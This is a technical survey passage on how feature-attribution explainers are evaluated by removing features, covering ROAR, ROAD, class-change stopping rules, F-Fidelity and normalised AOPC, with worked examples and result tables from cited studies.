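In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) argued that the shape of the removed area can reveal the image's class. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a new model can learn to recognise. A more precise explanation may then lead to a smaller fall in accuracy.

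*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) credits Rong and colleagues with finding that ROAR ranks explainers inconsistently when the least important features are removed first instead of the most important. Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels, which makes the gap's outline harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%. Rong and colleagues report more consistent rankings with ROAD, but *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that popular measures including ROAD still give quite inconsistent results across models, datasets and training lengths.

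#### Negative scores that survive

Cai and colleagues attribute this to negative scores. Suppose that 60 of 100 images of the digit 7 and all 100 images of the digit 1 contain the same vertical stroke. The stroke is evidence for a 1, so an explainer gives it a positive score in the ones and a negative score in the sevens. Removing the highest-scoring features deletes the stroke from the ones but leaves it in the sevens. Before removal, 62.5% of the images with the stroke were ones. Afterwards, all the images that still have it are sevens, so the new model can use the stroke to identify a 7. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which such features become more informative about the class after removal.

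A feature can raise the model's raw score for a class and still get a negative attribution. If it adds 0.5 to the raw score of the predicted class and 1.0 to that of every other class, the probability of the predicted class falls. Negative scores on an object's pixels are therefore not necessarily explainer errors.

The problem should be most severe at large budgets. At 90%, the only remaining pixels are the tenth with the lowest scores, which include the most negative ones. Cai and colleagues ran ROAR at this budget on three image datasets, along with the reverse test, keep and retrain, which removes the lowest-scored 90%. The first figure in each cell is the new model's accuracy in ROAR, where lower is better, and the second is its accuracy in keep and retrain, where higher is better:

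| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 88.9 / 94.4 | 74.1 / 72.6 | 62.2 / 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 / 97.3 | 84.2 / 83.5 | 65.9 / 62.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.0 / 99.0 | 79.5 / 83.9 | 60.7 / 72.0 |
| Random scores | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |

Under ROAR, all three explainers do worse than random on every dataset, and integrated gradients ranks last among them on MNIST and first on STL-10. Under keep and retrain, integrated gradients ranks first on all three datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is within the noise.

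Cai and colleagues see this consistency as evidence for keep and retrain, partly because they expect integrated gradients, for theoretical reasons, to perform best. That argument is somewhat circular, since the purpose of the test is to find out which explainer is best. When integrated gradients did little better than random scores on SwinT in their fine-tuning tests, they looked for the fault in the explainer.

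The table also gives a reason to doubt keep and retrain. The new model does better with a tenth of the pixels chosen by an explainer than with a random tenth, whether the explainer ranked them highest or lowest. Some of the information may therefore come from which pixels remain, not from their values. This would make an explainer look worse in ROAR but better in keep and retrain.

#### Substitutes that the new model can learn to use

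Retraining also makes redundancy harder to handle. In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, Salih (2025) repeatedly removed the feature that SHAP ranked highest, retrained the model and computed new SHAP scores. On simulated data with 20 partly correlated features, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) stayed at 0.7899 through the first two removals and fell to 0.7539 after the third. SHAP would therefore have looked useless in a benchmark that removed only one or two features.

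In a model of wine quality based on real data, removing alcohol content lowered the share of variance explained from 0.292 to 0.264, and removing density as well lowered it to 0.145. Two explainers that both rank alcohol first would tie when one feature is removed, but their scores could differ sharply when two are removed if only one of them ranks density second. Salih tested only one explainer, so he shows how redundancy could change a ranking but did not observe such a change.

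On tabular data, retraining may not separate explainers at all. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ran ROAR with five explainers on two datasets, Adult and Credit. The areas under the accuracy curves ranged only from 0.3940 to 0.4005 on Adult and from 0.3743 to 0.3834 on Credit, and the confidence intervals of neighbouring explainers overlapped. *AGOP-IxG* concludes that all five find comparably important columns, but notes that retrained models can switch to correlated columns. ROAR alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. The experiment also ranked the columns by attributions averaged over many rows, so it provides little evidence about whether the explanation of any single prediction is right.

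Image results can be much clearer. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the paper's own explainer caused the sharpest fall in accuracy, to about 30% at a removal budget of 50%.

#### How much the new model adds

Retraining can show whether the remaining features contain enough information for a new model to do the task, but not whether the original model used the removed features. Similarly, Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model, while the other tests examine a fixed one.

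In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a fully retrained network given a random tenth of the pixels reached 78.6% accuracy on MNIST, 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.2% on STL-10. When they retrained only the final layer, accuracy was 32.9%, 19.1% and 15.3%. Most of the fully retrained networks' accuracy thus depended on relearning the earlier layers.

Retraining only the final layer changes the original model less than full retraining does, and Cai and colleagues say it is about 100 times faster. But the earlier layers still receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the method reduces the problem of unnatural inputs without removing it. These unfamiliar inputs may partly explain the low accuracies.

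### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator can check whether an explainer is accurate only about its top features by removing one band of the ranking at a time, for example the top 10%, then the next 10% with the first band restored, and so on. Each test removes the same amount of the input, so a difference between bands can't be due to removing more of it. If removing the second band affects the model no more than removing the same number of random features ranked below the first band, the ranking is probably unreliable in the second band. Redundancy can still distort the results, because a feature in one band may have a substitute in another.

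The evaluator can detect redundancy by comparing joint and separate removals. In the four-feature model, removing features 3 and 4 separately lowers the output by a total of 3, but removing them together lowers it by 19. Testing every pair is practical for a table with 20 columns, which has 190 pairs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, so the evaluator would have to test a few large regions instead.

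The simplest way to check whether unnatural inputs are affecting the rankings is to repeat the test with other replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on these values. If two explainers change places when 70% of pixels are replaced with black but not when they are blurred, the replacement is a more likely cause than the explanations. Reporting results by predicted class can reveal a replacement value that the model associates with one class.

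A stronger design is to train one model on randomly masked inputs from the start, as Hase and colleagues and Turbé and colleagues did, and then compute and test all attributions on that model. Because the training masks are random, their shape can't reveal the class. Every explainer is also tested on the same model, whereas ROAR trains a new one for each explainer and budget. If a ranking still changes with the budget, unnatural inputs are a less likely cause, and the evaluator can use bands and joint removals to look for other causes. The main drawback is that the results apply to the specially trained model, so this design can't be used to audit a model that is already in use.

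## Letting the model's response set the number for each input

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose k or τ can instead let the model's output determine how many features to remove. In the simplest version, the evaluator removes features from the top of the ranking until the predicted class changes, then scores the explanation by the number removed (lower is better).

### Stopping when the predicted class changes

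Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used the term "switching point" for the share of words removed by the time the prediction changes. In the ten-word film review, masking "wonderful" and "truly" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.55. If masking "acting" as well lowers it to 0.41, the prediction changes at the third word and the switching point is 0.3. The evaluator needs only the predicted class, so the test also works when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

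Nguyen tried it on film reviews and on messages from two newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. For a small neural network, these were the average percentages of words removed before the prediction changed:

| Explainer | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 68.4 | 88.8 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7 | 53.3 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6 | 25.9 |
| Omitting one word at a time | 6.4 | 26.6 |
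| Gradients | 6.4 | 22.3 |

Nguyen's other measure, the average drop over the first ten words, hardly separates the last three explainers on the newsgroup messages (0.139, 0.142 and 0.142). The switching point puts gradients about four percentage points ahead of omission. Nguyen suggests that evidence about a topic is spread over more words than evidence about sentiment, in which case a measure limited to ten words would miss much of it.

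Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the same procedure to attention weights. The ideal comparison was with the smallest set of removals that changes the prediction, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they compared attention with other rankings instead. If another ranking changes the prediction with fewer removals, attention has missed a smaller set. In ten of the 16 models that mix information between words before applying attention, a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test texts.

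Diffuse attributions gain nothing under this rule, because removing more features makes the score worse. But the score depends heavily on how confident the model is. In the additive ten-feature model used earlier, suppose the class changes once the output has fallen by a certain amount. T (the exact attribution) and A (the exaggerated one) tie again, while B has the faulty order:

| Fall needed to change the class | Features removed for T and A | Features removed for B |
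|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.78 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 8 |

The test detects B's mistake only at intermediate levels of confidence. Confident predictions also need more removals, so they weigh more in an average over inputs. On the film reviews, Nguyen found that the network's confidence and the switching point had a rank correlation of 0.93 for LIME with 500 samples and 0.81 for gradients. Comparing explainers on the same predictions is still reasonable, but a difference between two models may reflect their confidence more than the explanations.

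### Inputs whose class never changes

A classifier assigns a class even to a blank input. If it assigns the original input the same class, the prediction may never change, however many features the evaluator removes. Serrano and Smith replaced the last remaining item with a vector of zeros and excluded texts whose prediction still hadn't changed.

If each explainer's average excludes the inputs whose predictions it never changed, the comparison can reverse. Suppose explainer P changes the predictions for four texts after removing 10%, 10%, 60% and 60% of the words. Explainer Q changes the first two after removing 15% and never changes the others. P is better on every text, but Q looks better when only changed predictions are averaged, with 15% against P's 35%. Counting each failure as 100% raises Q's average to 57.5%.

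*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids excluding inputs by checking at every budget whether the predicted class differs from the original and averaging the results. If the prediction changes at the third of ten words and stays changed, it differs at eight of the ten budgets, so the score is 0.8. A prediction that never changes scores zero. If a prediction changes back, the budgets at which it matches the original add nothing to the score.

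Many predictions also change only after the evaluator has removed most of the input. For some of Serrano and Smith's models, the median was close to 100% of the items. A poor ranking isn't necessarily the cause. They suggest that recurrent networks spread the information from a few words across the whole text, and predictions changed much sooner in models that mix information only between neighbouring words. They also warn that a change of output is too coarse a signal for tasks such as translation, where removing almost any item may change the output.

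The rule is still used despite these problems. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists the fraction of tokens needed for a "decision flip" among measures of faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* applies the rule to image classifiers, replacing the removed input with zeros. On ConvNeXt, the prediction changed after 21% of the input was removed using Ra-NEM, the paper's own explainer, and after 53% was removed using integrated gradients.

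### Seven explainers on three sets of time series

Schlegel and Keim lowered a percentile cutoff from the 99th to the 25th, which removed between about 1% and 75% of the time points, and recorded when the prediction changed. They tested seven explainers with 16 kinds of replacement on the training series of three datasets. FordA and FordB contain sensor readings in two classes, and ElectricDevices has seven classes. With zeros as the replacement, these numbers of series changed class:

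| Explainer | FordA (of 3,601) | FordB (of 3,636) | ElectricDevices (of 8,926) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1,744 | 1,777 | 7,227 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,746 | 1,777 | 8,566 |
| DeepLIFT | 1,743 | 1,777 | 8,782 |
| Occlusion | 2,029 | 1,614 | 5,249 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1,746 | 1,777 | 8,100 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 1,744 | 1,777 | 7,959 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,743 | 1,777 | 7,944 |

Six of the explainers are within three series of each other on FordA and exactly tied on FordB, but they are unlikely to be equally good. The model probably assigns almost any heavily altered series to one default class, as Baer and colleagues suspected their networks did, so nearly any ranking eventually changes the prediction for series from the other class. The same count of 1,743 or 1,744 recurs on FordA when the replacement is the dataset's highest value, its lowest value or a random value. Schlegel and Keim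 similarly suspect that the FordB model learned to recognise one class and puts everything else in the other.

Random rankings might therefore do about as well, but Schlegel and Keim don't report a random control. Occlusion's lead on FordA isn't strong evidence in its favour, because it came last on the other two datasets, and also on FordA when they replaced whole stretches of the series with unusually low values (1,639 changes, against 2,088 for saliency).

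The counts also leave out how much of the series the evaluator had to remove before the prediction changed. In a series of 500 points, one explainer might change the prediction after five points and another after 375, and both would add one to their totals. Schlegel and Keim recorded how many points they removed and say that fewer is better, but their tables compare the explainers only by the counts. On FordB, Kernel SHAP changed 3,472 predictions when they set whole stretches to zero, but only after they had removed many values.

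A better report would give the percentage of predictions changed within each budget, for example 1%, 5%, 20% and 75% of the features. The median number of features removed is also informative, and evaluators can often bound it even when many predictions never change. When features were replaced with zeros on FordA, six explainers each changed only 48% of the predictions, so their medians are above the 75% limit. Occlusion changed 56%, so its median is within the limit.

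### Choosing the length with the largest effect

Chrysostomou and Aletras select a length for each text without requiring the class to change:

1. Rank the words by their scores.
2. Mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a cap of N words.
3. After each step, measure how far the model's class probabilities have moved from those for the full text.
4. Keep the length that moved them furthest.

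The cap N is the preset share described earlier, 10% or 20% of the text. Testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text, instead of word by word, cut the average time for a medical abstract from 1.99 to 0.26 seconds with little effect on the scores.

If the changes for one to four words are 0.30, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47, the rule selects two words. If they are 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, it selects four, although the first word accounts for nearly all of the change. For an additive model whose words all support the prediction, the rule always selects the maximum length, so it is equivalent to using a fixed share.

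In practice, too, the result depends mainly on the cap. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled it, the average lengths roughly doubled as well:

| Dataset | Average length with the original cap | With the cap doubled |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 16% (cap 20%) | 30% (cap 40%) |
| AG (news articles) | 16% (cap 20%) | 33% (cap 40%) |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 15% (cap 20%) | 29% (cap 40%) |
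| Evidence Inference (medical abstracts) | 7.5% (cap 10%) | 14.7% (cap 20%) |

If the rule were finding the number of words that mattered, a higher cap should have made much less difference.

They also let the procedure choose which explainer to use for each text, and whether to use separate words or a run of adjacent ones. Each cell in the next table gives the deletion score, then the retention score. They rescaled both so that higher is better. The first three rows use separate words, and the first two use the best single explainer for the dataset.

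| Selected for each text | SST | AG | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.80 / 0.43 |
| Length | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.11 | 0.82 / 0.37 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.09 | 0.84 / 0.38 |
| Length, explainer and type | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.06 | 0.88 / 0.49 |

Selecting only the length slightly raised the deletion score on the two long-text datasets and slightly lowered it on the other two. Most of the improvement came from selecting the explainer.

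#### Is the comparison circular?

At least for deletion, the gain in score largely follows from how the length is selected. The procedure selects the length that changes the output most, and the deletion score rewards a large change in the output. If both steps used the same measure and the search included the cap of N words, the selected length could never score lower than the cap, even with a random ranking. The small losses on short texts may come from differences in the measure or in rounding. Selecting the best of several explainers raises the score in the same way.

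The higher deletion score is weak evidence that the search found a more faithful explanation than a fixed length would have. The changes in output are still real, and someone who only wants a set of words with a large effect on the model can reasonably search for one. Retention is a more independent check because the procedure doesn't use it to select anything, and selecting only the length lowered retention on all four datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this to the shorter explanations, which is plausible but doesn't make the deletion score stronger evidence of faithfulness.

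An evaluator could measure the advantage by running the same search on random scores. Selecting the length using one replacement value and scoring it using another would also help. Ra-NEM raises a similar issue because its training directly optimises insertion and deletion scores. An explainer that lowers the output quickly will tend to change the class quickly too, so Ra-NEM's good result on the class-change test is not fully independent evidence.

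### Fine-tuning and limited random removal

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, use the model's response differently. They remove only a small random part of each explanation and look at how the effect changes as the explanation grows. Their method has three steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to a share β of their features masked at random (10% by default).
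2. Take the s highest-scored features and remove a random share α of them (50% by default), but never more than β of the whole input.
3. Repeat the removal 50 times and average the loss of accuracy.

A matching retention test removes random features from outside the top s. One copy of the model is enough for all explainers, as with the randomly masked training described earlier.

#### Finding how many features matter

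Zheng and colleagues claim that the curve of scores against s can reveal how many features matter. Suppose an input has 100 features, of which some are decisive and the rest hardly matter. With the default settings, the test removes half of the top s features until s = 20, and ten features from then on. The table shows how many decisive features it removes on average:

| Decisive features and ranking | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 | s = 80 |
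|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, ranked correctly | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 20, ranked correctly | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40, ranked correctly | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20, ranked at random | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With 20 decisive features, the effect peaks at s = 20, where the cap begins to apply (β × 100 / α). With 10 or 40, the effect is roughly flat between the true number and 20. An evaluator can't tell from one curve which end of the flat stretch is the true number, but changing β moves only the end set by the cap.

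Their theorem covers correct rankings based on Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. It assumes that features fall into groups of equal importance, that these groups have the same sizes in every input, and that the fine-tuned model handles the removals. The result is therefore one number per dataset, not one per input, and it depends on already having a good ranking. In the last row of the table, the curve bends at 20 only because of the cap, although it doesn't fall afterwards.

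They checked the claim on coloured images of handwritten digits, resized so the digit covered 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the picture. The curves had flat stretches that matched the digit's size, but they bent gradually instead of having sharp corners. This is encouraging, though a digit on a plain background is close to the ideal case of one important group and one unimportant one.

#### Ranking explanations of known quality

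To test whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to one attribution, producing six versions with a known order. They compared F-Fidelity with ordinary deletion, ROAR and R-Fidelity, an earlier method that removes a random part of the explanation without fine-tuning the model. The table gives the rank correlation between each deletion test's ranking and the correct order, averaged over explanation sizes from 5% to 95%. A correlation of 1 means the ranking is correct, and −1 means it is reversed.

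| Image dataset and original explainer | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.57 | −0.76 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.53 | −0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.42 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Ordinary deletion and ROAR sometimes gave better scores to the noisier explanations, which is a serious failure. F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. In two rows R-Fidelity did almost as well, so random removal accounts for most of the improvement there. Fine-tuning made a large difference in the other two. Detecting added noise is probably easier than ranking different explainers whose errors are more systematic.

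Fine-tuning helps most when the original model handles missing features badly. Masking 10% of the pixels lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 network from 73% to 42%, but the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. A recurrent model of film-review sentiment lost less than three points of accuracy without fine-tuning, and ordinary deletion already ranked its explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that already handle missing features well.

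The fine-tuned copy's predictions agree less with the original model's as β rises. Zheng and colleagues consider 10% a good compromise, and the Grad-CAM maps they show for the two versions look similar.

### Cost, confidence and fairness

Stopping when the predicted class changes can require running the model once for every feature, though Schlegel and Keim's cutoffs limit this to at most 75 runs per explainer. Chrysostomou and Aletras use 2% steps and need only about five or ten runs. F-Fidelity needs many more because it makes 50 random removals at each of 19 sizes. That is 950 runs per input for deletion alone, plus the fine-tuning.

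F-Fidelity is still faster to run than ROAR. For two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues measured 4,026 seconds for F-Fidelity and 7,378 for ROAR. At the same rates, ten explainers would take roughly 8,400 seconds with F-Fidelity and 36,900 with ROAR.

Model confidence also affects F-Fidelity, because F-Fidelity measures changes in accuracy and removes few features. In the ten-feature model, a 10% limit means removing at most one feature, which lowers the output by at most 0.30. If the predicted class changes only after the output falls by 0.60, every explainer scores zero on that input. Chrysostomou and Aletras's rule responds to smaller changes because it uses probabilities.

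F-Fidelity has the fairest budget for comparing explainers because it removes the same number of features for each one at a given s. Stopping at a class change is also fair if the evaluator includes the same inputs for every explainer, because the number of features removed is the score. Selecting a length separately for each explainer is harder to defend. On the medical abstracts, the average selected length was 6.6% of the text for attention and 8.4% for DeepLIFT, or about 24 and 30 words. The earlier fix, using the same length for every explainer on a given text, would also work here, with random removal of the same number of words as a control.

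## Averaging over many numbers of features

An evaluator can test many numbers of features and average the results, so that no single number determines the ranking. The average still depends on which numbers are included and how they are weighted.

### From a curve to a single score

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in output as the evaluator removes features in order of importance. For an input with N features,

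AOPC = (1/N) × the sum over i = 1, …, N of [f(x) − f(x without the top i features)].

On a graph, this is roughly the area between a horizontal line at the original output and the falling curve, divided by the width. The measure already had a cutoff when Wojciech Samek and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They split each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels, filled the regions with random values one after another, and stopped after 100 regions, when 15.7% of the image had changed.

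In the ten-feature model used earlier, the AOPC over all ten budgets is 0.766 for both T (the exact attribution) and A (the exaggerated one), and 0.716 for B, which has the faulty order. As with a fixed count, T and A tie, and B does not benefit from its diffuse scores.

For images, most researchers report two areas under the curve that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018. To compute the deletion area, they set the top-ranked pixels to zero, and a lower area is better. To compute the insertion area, they restore pixels to a blurred copy in the same order, and a higher area is better. With the same budgets and replacement values, the deletion area equals the original output minus the AOPC, so the deletion area and the AOPC rank explainers identically.

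In an additive model with a single replacement value, the insertion area, like the earlier retention test, adds no information beyond the deletion area. With real classifiers, the two areas can rank explainers differently. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 explainers using 100-step curves. The absolute gradient had the worst deletion area, at 0.280, while a version of integrated gradients that follows a path from an image generator had 0.136. On insertion, the absolute gradient was slightly better, with 0.346 against 0.335. Both tests filled the gaps with the same average colour, so the disagreement must come from interactions between pixels.

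Shanklin and colleagues write the area under the insertion curve as the model's expected output when a step of the curve is drawn at random and that step's pixels are restored. Each step's probability is its weight in the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The area is therefore a weighted average over numbers of restored pixels, and the evaluator sets the weights by choosing which numbers to test.

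### Two curves that cross

Suppose two explainers, P and Q, produce these deletion drops (invented numbers):

| Features removed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

P finds a few very influential features at once and then adds little. Q starts slowly but overtakes P when about 9% of the features are gone. The same two curves support either ranking:

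| Summary of the curve | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the five levels | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Plain average without the 50% level | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| Trapezoid area from 1% to 50%, divided by its width | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| The same area on a logarithmic axis | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The plain average gives each of the five levels equal weight, so the three lowest together get 60%. The trapezoid area weights each stretch of the curve by its width. The stretch from 20% to 50% covers 30 of the 49 percentage points, so the three lowest levels get only 29% of the weight. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 1% to 5% is wider than the one from 20% to 50%, so P ranks ahead again.

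These summaries are all correct. Someone who will read only the top few features should prefer P, and someone who wants to find everything the model relied on should prefer Q. If a paper publishes only "0.60 and 0.61", readers can't tell that they face this choice.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* proves that if the best set of n features always lies inside the best set of n + 1, the order with the best insertion area is also the best at every budget, so no other explainer's curve can cross above it. But benchmarks compare imperfect explainers, whose curves can still cross each other.

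### The levels that benchmarks use

DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the five results. They chose percentages because their datasets range from about 16 tokens per input to almost 4,800. But on the shortest inputs, the 1% and 5% levels can both round up to the same single token, so the average counts the result of removing that token twice.

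Their formula also includes a level at which nothing is removed and therefore divides by six instead of five. Every explainer has a drop of zero at that level, so the ranking stays the same, but the scores shrink by a sixth. P's average would be 0.50 instead of 0.60. Two papers that both report "AOPC at five levels" can differ by this factor if one follows the formula and the other takes a plain average.

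On this average, LIME has the best deletion score on six of the seven datasets, and gradients beat attention weights on all seven. The agreement across such different texts is reassuring, but DeYoung and colleagues publish only the averages, so readers can't check whether attention does better at 1% and worse at higher percentages.

Studies from 2026 use several other grids. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removes 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens. If P's and Q's curves are straight between the known points, Q leads P by 0.85 to 0.66 on this grid, whereas the two nearly tied on the ERASER levels. Huang and Chan go up to 100% in 5% steps, and Kavak and Wachinger do so in 100 steps.

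### A cutoff at 20%

In *Doctor XAvIer*, Ngai and Rudzicz compute an area up to their 20% cutoff, which they call "just an estimate". Their model predicts a patient's diagnosis from 549 features, such as age, blood pressure and the symptoms mentioned in a conversation with a doctor. They plot accuracy against the share of features removed and divide the area by its largest possible value, so lower is better:

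| Diagnosis | Test cases | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 20 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Influenza | 19 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Depression | 14 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| COPD (a lung disease) | 11 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Other | 9 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Osteoporosis | 5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 3 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Integrated gradients leads for every diagnosis, but the groups are small. A single changed prediction moves accuracy by 33 percentage points in the diabetes group, which has three cases, and by five points in the largest group. Ngai and Rudzicz attribute the erratic diabetes curves to the lack of cases.

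The Pareto principle is a weak reason for the cutoff, because a fifth of this model's inputs need not produce most of its predictions. A fifth of 549 is about 110 features, probably far more than the number of symptoms mentioned in one conversation. The cutoff may matter little here, because the curves for integrated gradients fall visibly faster for every diagnosis except diabetes. With curves like P's and Q's, moving the cutoff from 10% to 20% would change the winner. The trapezoid areas divided by their widths are 0.55 for P and 0.43 for Q up to 10%, and 0.591 for P and 0.596 for Q up to 20%.

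### Why raw areas are not comparable between models

An AOPC of 0.25 may be nearly perfect for one model and poor for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two additive models of four features. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. The exact attribution gets an AOPC of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are perfect, and the second scores higher only because that model relies on fewer features.

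Interactions between features can make the gap even larger. In a third model, either of two features is enough to add 0.7 to the output, and either of two others is enough to add 0.3. The best possible removal order scores 0.60. In a fourth model, each pair adds the same amount as before, but only when both of its features are present, and the worst possible order scores 0.65. A completely backward explanation of the fourth model would therefore outscore a perfect explanation of the third.

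Edin and colleagues' remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the features could achieve for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The best order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the ten-feature model, the lowest and highest values are 0.334 and 0.766, so B's 0.716 becomes 0.88. The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, apparently by mistake, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest.

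#### Finding the limits

The exact version tries every order, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 words. Twelve words have about 479 million orders, but the search needs just 4,096 model runs, one for each subset of the words, because the output depends only on which words are missing.

For longer texts, they use beam search. The program starts with the words whose removal has the largest effect, extends each partial order by every remaining word, keeps the B best results and repeats this until the orders include every word. A second search looks for the lowest score in the same way. They double B until the limits stop changing. With B = 5, the calculation for the language model BERT took about a minute on a text of 100 features and ten minutes on one of 512 tokens.

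A search width of B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but the news articles in AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in those articles matter only in combination, so a narrow search discards them too early. If B is too small, the search may miss the true maximum, which makes explainers look closer to perfect than they are.

Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing, which scores each word by the effect of zeroing it, should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. That would be true of an additive model. When words interact, ranking them by their separate effects can miss the best order, and the AG-News result suggests that even a search that rechecks the effects after every removal can miss it.

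#### Which rankings changed

Edin and colleagues applied eight explainers to 12 language models. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between the raw and normalised rankings on the longer texts, first for deletion and then for retention. A correlation of 1 means that normalising did not change the ranking.

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
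| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG-News (news articles) | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

Normalising mostly changed the order of the models, but for retention on SNLI the models kept their order and some explainers changed places. Edin and colleagues consider normalising unnecessary for comparing explainers on one model and one dataset, but say they tested too few cases to rule out a need for it.

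The correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 show that normalising can matter a little. It can't change the order of the explainers on a single input, but it changes how much each input counts in the average. Suppose the limits are 0.2 and 0.3 for one text and 0 and 1 for another. If explainer A scores 0.30 and 0.50 on the two texts and explainer B scores 0.20 and 0.62, A has a slightly lower raw average (0.40 against 0.41). After normalising, A is far ahead (0.75 against 0.31), because the first text now counts as much as the second.

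Raw scores are especially misleading when used to compare models, as Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading venues doing. Tropeano and colleagues also compare raw scores across models to measure how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 8B lowered its accuracy on SST-2 from 78% to 49%, about as good as guessing between two classes, and raised LIME's averaged deletion score from 0.105 to 0.238. Without the lowest and highest possible scores for each version of the model, we can't tell whether the explanations improved or the range of possible scores changed.

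#### Long texts

Normalising doesn't solve every problem with averages. Edin and colleagues point out that most words in a long text hardly affect the prediction, so most steps of the curve add no information. For example, suppose an additive model is given a 100-word text in which five words contribute 0.20 each and the rest contribute nothing. A perfect ranking gets an AOPC of 0.98. A ranking that puts five irrelevant words first and the five relevant ones next gets 0.93, or 0.95 after normalising. A reader who looked at its top five words would see none that affect the prediction, and the ranking would score zero in a test with k = 5.

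### What the horizontal axis counts

The earlier problem of comparing tokens with longer spans also affects the horizontal axis of a curve. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) scores irregular image regions and builds its curves by inserting or deleting whole regions, while other methods use their own pixels or regions. If the axis shows the share of units removed, the first of 20 regions counts as 5% even if it covers 30% of the image. Plotting the share of pixels removed would be fairer.

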